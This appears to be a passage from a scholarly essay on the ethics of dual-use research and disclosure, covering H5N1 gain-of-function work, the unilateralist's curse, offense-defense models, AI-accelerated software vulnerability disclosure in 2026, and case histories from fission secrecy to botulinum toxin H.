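A scientist with doubts about her project may reason that someone else will soon produce the same knowledge. Abstaining would then only delay the same risk of misuse slightly, so she may as well proceed.

Douglas gives three answers. First, scientists' choices sometimes cause real delay. In January 2012, leading influenza researchers agreed to pause experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year, although any of them could have broken it. A year may be long enough to write a regulation or start developing a defence. Second, small delays can add up, because later discoveries build on earlier ones. Third, a person can have reason not to join in a collective wrong even when her own share makes no difference, as many people think about their carbon emissions.

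The moratorium is good evidence that a group can delay a line of research, but weaker evidence that one scientist acting alone can, since her restraint would have achieved little if the others had carried on. The case for abstaining alone therefore depends mostly on the point about collective wrongdoing, which not everybody accepts.

A better version of the argument is that a careful group should make the discovery first and warn others. Lewis and colleagues report that the Australian government reasoned partly in this way about mousepox. Another team might have made the same change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be. This is a serious reason to warn people, but a much weaker reason to repeat the experiment. The argument also depends on the warning helping careless people more than malicious ones.

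The argument that someone else will do the research anyway has two further weaknesses. First, every laboratory can make this argument about the others, and if they all act on it, their decisions make the prediction true. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of many independent actors decides for everyone. Second, the argument addresses only misuse. If two laboratories make the same virus, either can leak it, so a rival's project doesn't justify ignoring the accident risk of one's own.

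### Imposing risk on people who have not consented

Anyone in the world could catch a pandemic virus that escaped from a laboratory, and almost nobody has agreed to take that chance. The argument from consent can be put in three lines:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent.
2. Making a potential pandemic pathogen exposes people everywhere to such a risk, and they have not consented.
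3. So it is wrong to make one.

The first premise would forbid far too much, including driving, which puts pedestrians at risk without asking them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose work Selgelid discusses, therefore revises it. In his version, people have a right not to have risks imposed on them, but others may override that right if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits each person exposed.

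Road traffic arguably passes this test, since most of the people it endangers also depend on it. High-risk virology has more trouble passing, because someone in a country with weak health care shares the danger of a leak, and may be less able to survive one, but could be among the last to receive any resulting vaccine. Selgelid finds Hansson's condition too strict, because a little unfairness might be worth a very large benefit, and proposes that imposing a risk becomes more acceptable the more equitable the system is. On this view, wealthy countries that fund the work can make it more acceptable by reducing the danger to vulnerable people, sharing the benefits widely and compensating anyone harmed.

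Individual consent from billions of people is impossible, so Selgelid suggests public deliberation as a substitute. An American process could provide something like consent from Americans but not from anyone else, so he also wants consultation with other countries. This weaker form of the consent argument doesn't rule out the research, but it requires those who impose the risk to justify it, and a net saving of lives would not be enough by itself.

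### Responsibility for what other people do

Critics argue that people who foresee that their work could help someone commit mass murder bear some responsibility if it does. Scientists can sometimes foresee this, so on this view they must at least consider how their work is likely to be used, and sometimes they must not do the research.

Douglas and Savulescu argue that a scientist may share responsibility for a murder committed using her research, even though she didn't choose to kill. They compare her with an arms dealer, who can't escape all responsibility by pointing out that somebody else fired the weapon. They also argue that even if she deserves no blame for what a stranger does, the likely outcome can still make it wrong for her to do the research.

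The doctrine of double effect offers a more precise test. It allows an act with a foreseen bad effect if the act is not wrong in itself, nobody intends the bad effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good outweighs the bad. Suzanne Uniacke's example, as Selgelid retells it, is a driver who swerves away from a crowd and hits one pedestrian. In dual-use research, the harm is only possible and would come through someone else's decision, but Uniacke still thinks the comparison highlights scientists' responsibility for harms they both foresee and enable. Hardly any scientist intends the misuse, so in practice the verdict usually depends on the last condition, which again requires weighing benefits against risks.

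Another objection is that judging the uses of knowledge is somebody else's job. A lawyer argues for her client and relies on the legal system to produce just verdicts overall. A scientist could likewise pursue the truth and leave concerns about weapons to specialist bodies. Douglas takes this division of moral labour seriously because specialists would judge misuse better and avoid duplicated work. But it excuses the scientist only if the specialists actually assess misuse, and in 2014 he found that most funders and ethics committees did not consider it. Even with good institutions, he thinks scientists should make at least a cursory check when the danger is clear and severe, as it is in the cases that create a dual-use dilemma.

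The 2026 American policy partly addresses his complaint about institutions, because it includes plans for a central panel to review risky biology. But the process still starts with the scientist's own attestation, so she can't leave the judgement entirely to the panel.

Some scientists think the uses of knowledge are too unpredictable for anyone to make such judgements. Douglas replies that we have some basis for judgement when there is a clear route from a finding to a weapon and evidence that some group wants that weapon. Governments face similar uncertainty when they sell arms to rebels in a civil war, and nobody thinks this uncertainty allows them to ignore how the rebels will use the arms.

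### Precaution where harm is irreversible

The precautionary argument holds that uncertainty about the probability of catastrophic and irreversible harm does not justify risking it. Harm can be irreversible because no one can compensate a dead population or recall a published method. The argument adds that some experiments carry such a risk, and concludes that we should not do them.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that caution can also lead to catastrophe. Without the research, a natural pandemic might kill people whom better preparation would have saved, so a strong precautionary rule forbids both doing the research and refraining from it. He proposed applying precaution only to catastrophes above some threshold of likelihood. But someone has to choose the threshold, and as Selgelid notes, the likelihood of catastrophe might exceed it with or without the research.

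Selgelid illustrates the disagreement with invented figures for an H5N1 project:

| What happens | Chance without the research | Chance with it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic, no better control measures | 10% | 5% | 100 million |
| Natural pandemic, better control measures | 0 | 5% | 40 million |
| Research leads to a pandemic like a natural one, no better measures | 0 | 0.6% | 100 million |
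| Research leads to a pandemic like a natural one, better measures | 0 | 0.4% | 40 million |
| Research leads to a worse pandemic, no better measures | 0 | 0.06% | 2.5 billion |
| Research leads to a worse pandemic, better measures | 0 | 0.04% | 1 billion |
| No pandemic | 90% | 88.9% | 0 |

Multiplying each possible death toll by its probability and adding the results gives 10 million expected deaths without the research and 9.66 million with it. Someone who wants to minimise expected deaths should therefore do the research. Someone who follows the maximin rule, which compares only the worst outcomes, should not, because the worst outcome is 2.5 billion deaths with the research and 100 million without it.

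Neither maximizing expected value nor maximin is obviously the right rule. Selgelid describes a bet in which you pay $100,000 if a die shows a six and win $20,001 otherwise. On average you gain 83 cents, yet most people would be foolish to risk their house on it. Maximin would rule out a hugely beneficial project if its worst possible outcome, however improbable, were very slightly worse than the alternative's. He concludes that policy should reflect how much risk the public is willing to take.

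The expected-deaths calculation is also fragile. In expectation, the research saves 3 million lives by improving the response to a natural pandemic and causes 2.66 million deaths through accident or misuse. If the total chance that the research leads to a pandemic were 1.25 per cent instead of 1.1 per cent, and the expected deaths rose in proportion, the research would cause more deaths than it prevented. Nobody knows such a chance that precisely. When a calculation is this close and the research could lead to billions of deaths, some extra caution seems reasonable even to a person who dislikes precautionary principles.

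### Safer ways to the same benefit

The table includes only doing the research or not doing it, but critics of the H5N1 experiments usually favored a third option, seeking the same benefits through safer studies. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) takes its main premise from the Nuremberg Code, a foundational statement of the ethics of experiments on people. The Code permits an experiment that endangers human life only if the humanitarian benefits sufficiently offset the risk and no safer method could achieve them. By this standard, nobody should make a new pandemic pathogen if safer studies can deliver the same benefits.

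Defenders reply that safer studies often can't answer the same question. According to Selgelid, Casadevall and his colleagues argued that only the ferret experiments could show with certainty that H5N1 had the capacity to spread between mammals. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, thinks an alternative doesn't have to answer the same question, because different experiments can promote the same values. If people value the ferret study because it might save lives in a pandemic, then a vaccine study that might also save lives is an alternative, even though it answers a different question.

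This argument is persuasive when the purpose is protection. It is less persuasive to someone who values that particular piece of knowledge, since no substitute would provide it. Under Selgelid's principle of minimising risk, we should choose the safer study when the benefits are equal, but critics sometimes miss that we don't have to accept a smaller benefit for the sake of safety. We have to weigh the extra benefit against the extra risk.

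### Protective work first

Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) apply a similar idea, which they call differential technology development, to whole fields. They argue that funders should speed up defences and slow down dangerous capabilities, because these do less harm if defences already exist when they arrive, and funders can influence which comes first. This is easier to accept than a ban because nobody has to decide that a line of research must never happen.

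One difficulty with developing defences first is that some seem to depend on knowing the attack. But a vaccine that worked against all influenza strains, or a stronger health system, would help against an engineered strain that nobody had described. Funders can support this work without creating any new threat. Other defences need details of a particular pathogen, but if it already circulates in nature, scientists can study it without modifying it.

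"Protection first" is hardest to apply when a defence depends on a feature that no existing pathogen has. The mousepox experiment may not be an example, even though its surprising result drew attention to the need for drugs. Lewis and colleagues report that another Australian group thought scientists could have predicted the result, and a prediction might have been enough to justify the drugs. If a defence can't be developed without making the threat, "protection first" can't settle whether to make it. It can still require containment, vaccination of the staff and a plan for responding to a leak before anyone begins.

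### One project and a less informative alternative

Suppose a virologist studies a bird virus that sometimes kills people but doesn't spread between them. She could test whether an altered live virus spreads among mammals, or she could study separate viral components that can't infect anyone, along with data from natural outbreaks. With the second approach, she could learn how some changes affect individual steps of infection, but not whether the whole virus would spread.

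Freedom of inquiry gives little reason to prefer either design, since the researcher would be doing science either way and a funder may prefer one without censoring the other. The value of knowledge favours the full experiment, but it is only one consideration. If a rival is about to run the full experiment, the researcher's restraint will do less to prevent misuse, though a second live virus would still add another chance of a leak.

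The consent argument favours the alternative, which exposes nobody to an escaped virus. She would still be responsible for misuse, however, and would have to consider what to publish, because results about the components might help a skilled attacker. Precaution is a clearer guide here than in the table, because the alternative avoids a laboratory catastrophe and still offers some protection against a natural one. This largely removes the deadlock Sunstein described.

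Selgelid's figures allow a rough estimate of how much information a researcher could give up in exchange for a safer experiment. In his example, the research has a 50 per cent chance of producing better control measures for a natural pandemic. Those measures would save 60 million lives in a pandemic that has a 10 per cent chance of happening, so having them for certain would save an expected 6 million lives. An alternative with no risk of causing a pandemic would be better than the full experiment if it had even a 6 per cent chance of producing the same measures. If the full experiment were ten times less likely to lead to a pandemic, the alternative would need a chance of about 46 per cent, almost as high as the full experiment's.

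So the case depends mostly on two factual questions: how likely the full experiment is to cause a catastrophe, and how much more protection it would lead to. The second is easy to misjudge, because a more informative experiment doesn't necessarily protect more people. If manufacturers would make the same vaccine whatever the result, the extra information would save nobody, and its value as knowledge would be the only benefit to weigh against the danger.

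Suppose instead that manufacturers could produce only one of two vaccines in time, and only the full experiment could show which would work. The objection that safer alternatives exist would then be much weaker. If the chance of a catastrophe were also very small, someone who counts expected deaths should probably support the experiment. Someone who cares mainly about the worst outcome might still oppose it, even with better data. Unless the virus is changing too fast to wait, the virologist still has a good reason to try the safer alternative first, because the results might show that the full experiment is unnecessary.

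## Models of who acts and who gains from disclosure

The virologist in the last example decides alone. Usually, several laboratories could run a similar experiment or publish a similar result, and only one has to go ahead for it to happen. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) calculate how often harm results when each acts on its own judgement, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse.

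Suppose ten laboratories have made the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40 per cent. If at least six of the ten had to agree before any could publish, the chance of publication would fall to about three in a million, even though each laboratory would be just as likely to err.

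Bidders at auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. If everyone guesses what an item is worth, the winner is probably someone who guessed too high.

In the general model behind the curse, each of N agents estimates the true value V of an initiative, with an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x, the chance that somebody acts on a harmful initiative is 1 − F(−V)^N. If there are five agents and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an initiative worth −1 goes ahead about 58 per cent of the time, one worth −2 about 11 per cent, and one worth −3 less than 1 per cent. So the curse mostly produces moderately bad decisions, unless the agents' estimates are very unreliable.

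Risk estimates may well be unreliable when the danger is a small chance of an enormous disaster. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that there is little data on such risks, so estimates depend on the model each person chooses, and different people reach very different conclusions.

Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Research cases are harder to classify. *Horsepox synthesis* (Lewis 2018) examines whether the horsepox work was an instance of the unilateralist's curse. Answering that requires knowing how many other groups could have made the virus and decided against it.

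### Shared mistakes and single vetoes

The three-in-a-million figure depends on the laboratories making mistakes independently, which is unlikely because scientists in one field read the same papers and compete for the same grants. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance of publication would be 5 per cent under either rule.

A less extreme case is more realistic. Suppose that one time in ten a misleading argument circulates through the field and raises each laboratory's chance of error to 41 per cent, and that otherwise the chance is 1 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent. The chance that at least one laboratory publishes falls from 40 to about 19 per cent, while the chance that six or more agree to publish rises thousands of times, to about 1.8 per cent. Voting is still much safer than letting any laboratory publish on its own. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The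 Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, note that majority voting can tolerate some correlation, but a vote offers little protection if a whole field overrates the value of its own work.

The opposite failure occurs when any one party can block an initiative. If a useful paper needs the consent of all ten laboratories, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the paper never appears. Bostrom and his co-authors treat this as a reversed form of the same curse, and mention the vetoes of the UN Security Council. A research project can face the same problem when it needs approval from a university committee, a funder and a journal. Each extra veto stops some useful work as well as some harmful work.

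### How to avoid deciding for everyone

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who act for the common good should become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, until the group is no longer biased. They suggest talking to the others, adjusting one's own estimate, or deferring to a group decision.

Laboratories can start by discussing whether to disclose a discovery, but they may not know who else has made it. Sharing the details may itself be the disclosure in dispute, and people often still disagree after hearing all the arguments.

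Someone who can't talk to the others can still lower her estimate of the value of publishing, much as a careful bidder lowers her bid. Her decision to publish matters only if nobody else publishes, so she should consider how far to trust a favourable estimate if everyone else has declined. In one version of the model, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate, but each of two agents should act only on an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations of the errors, and each of four only on one above 1. The three philosophers doubt that people can usually reason like this.

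*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a game theory essay, takes this reasoning further. If the others are silent because they think publication harmful, she should stay silent too. But if they all reason this way, she can't learn what they think from their silence and has only her own impression to go on. One solution is for each laboratory with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time. In the essay's example, fifteen laboratories each have a 75 per cent chance of judging correctly. If a paper is as likely to be harmful as useful, and both mistakes are equally bad, a laboratory with a favourable impression should publish about 14.5 per cent of the time. The error rates under four rules are then roughly as follows.

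| Rule for the fifteen laboratories | Harmful paper appears | Useful paper doesn't appear |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own impression | 99% | almost never |
| Each publishes 14.5% of the time if its impression is favourable | 43% | 18% |
| A majority vote decides | 2% | 2% |
| Any one can veto | almost never | 99% |

Rational caution therefore helps a good deal, but a vote helps far more, because it uses what all fifteen know. Research cited in the essay, in which firms bid quite rationally in federal auctions, is some evidence that people can reason this cautiously. But a firm that bids regularly can learn from overpaying, whereas a laboratory may face a decision about dangerous knowledge only once and never find out whether it chose well.

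The last remedy is to keep one's own opinion but defer to the group on what to do. A scientist could obey existing laws and customs if universal obedience would remove the unilateralist's curse, or press for a majority vote and accept the result. If no vote is possible, she could imagine how one would turn out and act on that. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA experiments before Asilomar created a procedure where none existed. National laws are less reliable because, when they differ, the research can go ahead in the most permissive country whatever the others decide.

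It is also unclear who should vote. A vote among the laboratories able to publish would favour enthusiasts, because it would leave out scientists who never developed the ability because they thought the work too dangerous. It would also leave out the public, who would bear most of the harm. Yet outsiders can't judge a dangerous secret without hearing it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the experts imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret, but this relies on the same experts whose judgement is in question.

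### Objections to deferring to the group

A principle of conformity might have stopped some of history's most valuable acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. The 2013 version of the paper mentions Galileo and concedes that the implication is embarrassing.

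"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several replies. People may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who did damage. The American public might have voted for Ellsberg's leak if they had been included in the vote. And past societies may have deferred so much to authority that the curse moved them towards a better balance. But if scientists are still too deferential for other reasons, removing the curse alone could make things worse. The paper suggests that this deference has weakened, now that science rewards originality and being first.

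*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the principle would further slow progress. It says that in the few areas that need caution, the potential harms are widely understood and well-meaning people acting alone are a minor factor. That may be true of weapons technology, the essay's example, but it describes high-risk biology poorly. The scientists behind the H5N1 and horsepox experiments meant well, and experts disagreed about how harmful the results were.

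Armstrong accepts the theory but thinks institutions often make individual caution unnecessary. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch such problems. He would reserve the principle for extreme risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. The distinction seems right, and it favors caution about publishing dangerous knowledge, since a method can't be withdrawn once it is published.

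A norm of deferring to one's peers could also help groups that are already powerful. It would help a criminal cartel, for example, because a cartel is weaker when each boss is ready to leave. Laboratories that had agreed to defer to each other could likewise suppress a report of their own failings. This is a good reason to include outsiders in decisions about disclosure, even though it is difficult to inform them.

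### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

The curse explains why harmful publications happen too often, but not which publications are harmful. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) address part of that question by examining whether publishing a finding leads to more or less deliberate misuse. They set aside the ordinary benefits of science, so publishing a finding could be bad for security and still be worthwhile.

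Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway, whether by rediscovering it or by getting it from another attacker. Those who gain most are therefore in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the finding but not to discover it themselves. Who they are depends on what the researchers release. A scientific insight helps capable groups that had almost reached it, finished code helps less capable ones, and a trained AI model helps people who couldn't afford to train their own.

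Defenders, too, gain from disclosure only if they lacked the knowledge and can use it. A fix must also be possible, someone must develop it, and it must reach the people at risk without too much cost or delay.

In a simple model, publishing a weakness reduces the danger only if the share of targets left unfixed is smaller than the share of attackers who would have found the weakness anyway. Suppose twenty groups would exploit a weakness if they knew about it, and fifteen would find it without help. Without publication or a fix, fifteen groups can attack every target. If publication leads to a fix that reaches 90 per cent of targets, twenty groups can attack the remaining tenth, which is a large improvement. But if only one group would have found the weakness, the same publication and fix replace one group that can attack every target with twenty that can attack a tenth of them, which is twice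 as bad. Publication without a fix would be twenty times as bad.

Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, computers can install it automatically, and attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a weakness in master-key systems, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the systems, building by building. Disclosure helps defenders even less with nuclear weapons, because the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. In biology the balance depends on the pathogen, since some viruses are easy to vaccinate against and others, such as HIV, still have no vaccine.

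Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly concerned about AI researchers who had borrowed the habits of computer security. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will harm security more often in AI than in software.

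They also argue, debatably, that a researcher should ignore the possibility that another group will soon publish the same thing, and ask what decision she would want the whole field to make. This stops laboratories from using each other as an excuse to publish. But if another group will publish next week whatever she does, withholding her work protects nobody and gives defenders a week less warning.

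### Software disclosure and the deadlines of 2026

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is computer security's standard compromise between secrecy and openness. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, waits for a patch, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, popularised a 90-day limit on the wait. The private report gives defenders a head start, and the deadline discourages the vendor from delaying. A biologist with a dangerous finding usually has nobody to tell in confidence who could fix the weakness within three months.

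A patch also discloses the flaw it fixes, because attackers can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong, and attack anyone who hasn't updated. Developing an exploit this way used to take skilled people days or weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, did it in half an hour in 2026 with a language model, after updates to React, a widely used tool for building websites.

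Anand argues that AI has undermined the 90-day limit in other ways. When he reported a critical flaw in an online shop that April, he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks, so others may have found it and kept quiet. Soon afterwards Hyunwoo Kim, who had found a flaw in the Linux operating system, agreed with Linux distributors to keep it secret for five days. Other people had found the same class of flaw independently and published within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

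Anand's cases show that rediscovery can now be very fast, which, on the model above, weakens the case for long secrecy. But Anand chose them to make a point, and they don't show how often attackers exploit a flaw after disclosure, or how many systems are still unpatched a month later. A short deadline also helps only if defenders can keep up, and there are signs that they can't. On a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), the maintainer Jeremy Stanley described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models. He also worried that AI companies might train on what users type and so reveal secret flaws to other users.

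The August issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reports that an AI system built by the security firm Mandiant found more than 100 critical flaws in two days. The June issue (2026) reports that the backlog at the main US vulnerability database had grown from about 13,000 entries to more than 27,000. The backlog measures cataloguing rather than patching, but it suggests that finding flaws has become easier than dealing with them. Melissa Hathaway makes the same argument in an article whose abstract appears in Schneier (2026), *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. She wants governments and companies to coordinate large-scale patching and invest in automated repair.

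Some institutions have shortened their deadlines. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now gives federal bodies as little as three days to fix the most critical flaws that attackers are already using. The AI company Anthropic, whose models find flaws in other people's software, will shorten its 90-day limit for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of sharing details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, or when a patch appears if that is sooner. The target for flaws already under attack is seven days.

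Two of Anthropic's other commitments show how hard it is to account for both fast attackers and slow defenders. The company will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. The delay still denies attackers a ready explanation of the flaw, but it protects users less if attackers can work one out from the patch in half an hour. Anthropic will also agree on a pace with any project before sending it large numbers of reports. This is considerate to volunteers, but somebody else may find a flaw while it is waiting to be reported.

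According to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the US government has set up a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to check flaws found by AI, remove duplicates and coordinate patches. If it works, it would address the bottleneck directly, which a shorter deadline can't do.

### Why a large lead may be hard to keep

Knowledge can spread through leaks as well as deliberate publication. Bostrom suggests that secrets may leak faster the further ahead their owner is. His example is military research, where a country might be unable to keep secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's. If so, inventing new generations faster wouldn't widen its lead, and both countries would reach more destructive weapons sooner.

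The conclusion depends on how leakage grows with the gap. Suppose a leader advances by one unit a year, and its rival makes no discoveries but gains a quarter of the gap between them each year through leaks. The gap settles at four units. If the leader doubles its speed, the gap and the rival's speed both eventually double. If instead everything beyond four units leaks at once, speeding up does not widen the lead. Bostrom advises a country that is already far ahead to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead.

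In threat characterisation, if a defender makes part of a weapon that no enemy is close to having, the defender's own laboratory may be the most likely place for an enemy to get it. This argument is much weaker if a rival is close behind or making progress by itself, and it offers no way to tell how close the rival is. Leaks may also make the leader less careful. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites a model of technological races in which a project with a large lead can spend more on safety, and spies tend to shrink that lead.

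### Quantities nobody has measured

The 40 per cent in the first example was calculated for ten laboratories with a 5 per cent error rate. At the same error rate, it would be 14 per cent with three laboratories and 92 per cent with fifty. With ten laboratories, it would be about 10 per cent at a 1 per cent error rate and 89 per cent at a 20 per cent error rate. Nobody has a good estimate of either the number of laboratories or the error rate for any dangerous experiment. Measuring the error rate would require knowing which publications were harmful, and a paper that has caused no disaster in ten years may still cause one.

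Shevlane and Dafoe list the factors that matter but don't say how much weight each should get, so two people could agree on every factor and still disagree about whether to publish. Attackers' skills are especially hard to assess because attackers have reason to hide them. The framework also deals mainly with deliberate misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest extending it to people who use a finding carelessly, but it doesn't cover an accident in the laboratory that made the discovery.

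Rediscovery is easier to study, at least in software, where a vendor can count the people who report the same flaw and measure the time between their reports. That count leaves out anyone who kept the flaw secret to use in an attack. In biology, even rediscoveries by well-meaning scientists go uncounted, because a scientist who decides not to publish a dangerous discovery rarely tells anyone.

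## Case histories of research that was withheld, published or stopped

### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

In early 1939, physicists in Paris and New York were trying to find out whether a uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits. If it released enough, each split could set off others, and the chain reaction might run a power station or explode. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's history drawn from interviews and the participants' papers, reports that nobody else was doing a similar experiment, though both groups thought laboratories everywhere were working on the question.

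Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep the results secret from Nazi Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Fermi believed a chain reaction was unlikely and thought the cautious course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would work.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group. In *The Intellectual Migration* he recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission released neutrons. By Weart's account, Szilard wrote more tentatively that physicists should perhaps keep such results out of print, and that he would send a cable if they agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group reported that fission releases neutrons.

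The Columbia group had found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's view and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed that authors everywhere send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Meanwhile, authors would share manuscripts privately with laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists and a laboratory in Washington agreed, as did Niels Bohr, though he had doubts.

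Joliot refused because he believed in open science and his group needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. As far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting the pact, and he doubted that everyone would keep to it or that private copies would stay out of Germany. An American press release helped convince him that the results were coming out anyway, although the neutrons it described were a harmless side effect. On 22 April his group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union, alerted their governments, and official research began.

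Self-censorship worked better a year later. Fermi and a student had measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which determined whether a reactor could use it. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but a senior colleague persuaded him to agree. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting the element later named plutonium. Two Berkeley physicists who hadn't seen the connection with fission research then published a closely related result, and other scientists protested.

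The protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was setting up a censorship committee. (Weart dates Breit's proposal to about the beginning of June 1940, and the official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, puts it in April.) Journal editors sent Breit their fission papers, and his committee decided which to hold back. He told the editors that he expected to publish those papers eventually, with their original dates, so authors wouldn't lose credit. Breit had an easier task than Szilard because France was falling to the German army and he needed only American journals to agree.

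German physicists later measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The case for withholding is unusually strong here, because publication could have corrected a specific German mistake. It is much less clear whether a German reactor would have led to a bomb before 1945.

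### Mousepox, 2001

The Australian researchers whose modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice published their result in full. The Australian government favoured publication, partly as a warning to other teams. Others argued that information about how someone might alter smallpox, which kills 30 per cent of the people it infects, could only endanger the public.

*Dual-use decision making* credits the mousepox experiment with bringing the dual-use dilemma to policymakers' attention. The anthrax letters later that year, which infected 22 people and killed five, made the paper look much more alarming.

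The fewer people who would have predicted the result, the more useful the paper was as a warning, but the more it also taught a potential attacker. Another Australian group claimed the result was predictable, in which case publication did less harm but there was also less reason to do the experiment. Defenders of the paper therefore have to argue that it helped people working on countermeasures more than it helped attackers. Work on smallpox drugs did follow. Lewis and colleagues nevertheless think the case for disclosure may have to be stronger here than for most findings, because the worst outcome would threaten civilisation.

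### The H5N1 transmission papers, 2011–12

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had produced an H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. He called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", as *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who works in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. The US government had funded both projects.

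Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The journals consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government but can't forbid publication. Shinomiya and colleagues note that there was no precedent for withholding the results of an approved, publicly funded project after the authors had submitted them.

In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that neither paper be published with the details needed to repeat the work. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main reason was that the benefits for vaccines, treatments and surveillance didn't justify the risk of misuse. Accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the experiments were at first a secondary concern.

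*A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes a plan to give the details to authorised researchers, since the board didn't want to withhold them from everyone. But no system existed for this, and someone would have had to choose the recipients in every country that monitored bird flu. In February 2012 a WHO-convened meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. It now supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. It said the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse, and that new evidence strengthened the case for using the mutations in surveillance. The revisions also made clear that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than many people had assumed from his public remarks. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained in a letter to the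 government that officials had designed the meeting to produce this result. The papers appeared in May and June, after the Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence for his paper.

The board judged different manuscripts with different information in December and March, so it may have been wrong both times or neither. At most, the reversal shows that a unanimous expert vote can be fragile when the experts have to rely on an early draft and the author's own dramatic description.

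Supporters of the research pointed out that all of Fouchier's mutations already existed in natural bird flu viruses, though not together in one strain, so nature might produce the combination. Opponents thought that he had created a danger rather than studied an existing one, and publication couldn't settle that disagreement. The influenza researchers began their moratorium in January 2012 to give themselves time to explain the benefits and governments time to review their rules, and it outlasted the dispute over the papers by more than six months. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) observe in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the wider debate later shifted from misuse to accidents. This makes sense, since nobody could take back the published papers, but governments could still decide whether more laboratories should make such viruses.

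### Botulinum toxin H, 2013

In a sick baby, Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health found a botulinum toxin that seemed to resist existing antitoxins. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on the toxin in October 2013 without its genetic sequence, because Arnon feared the sequence might help someone make a weapon.

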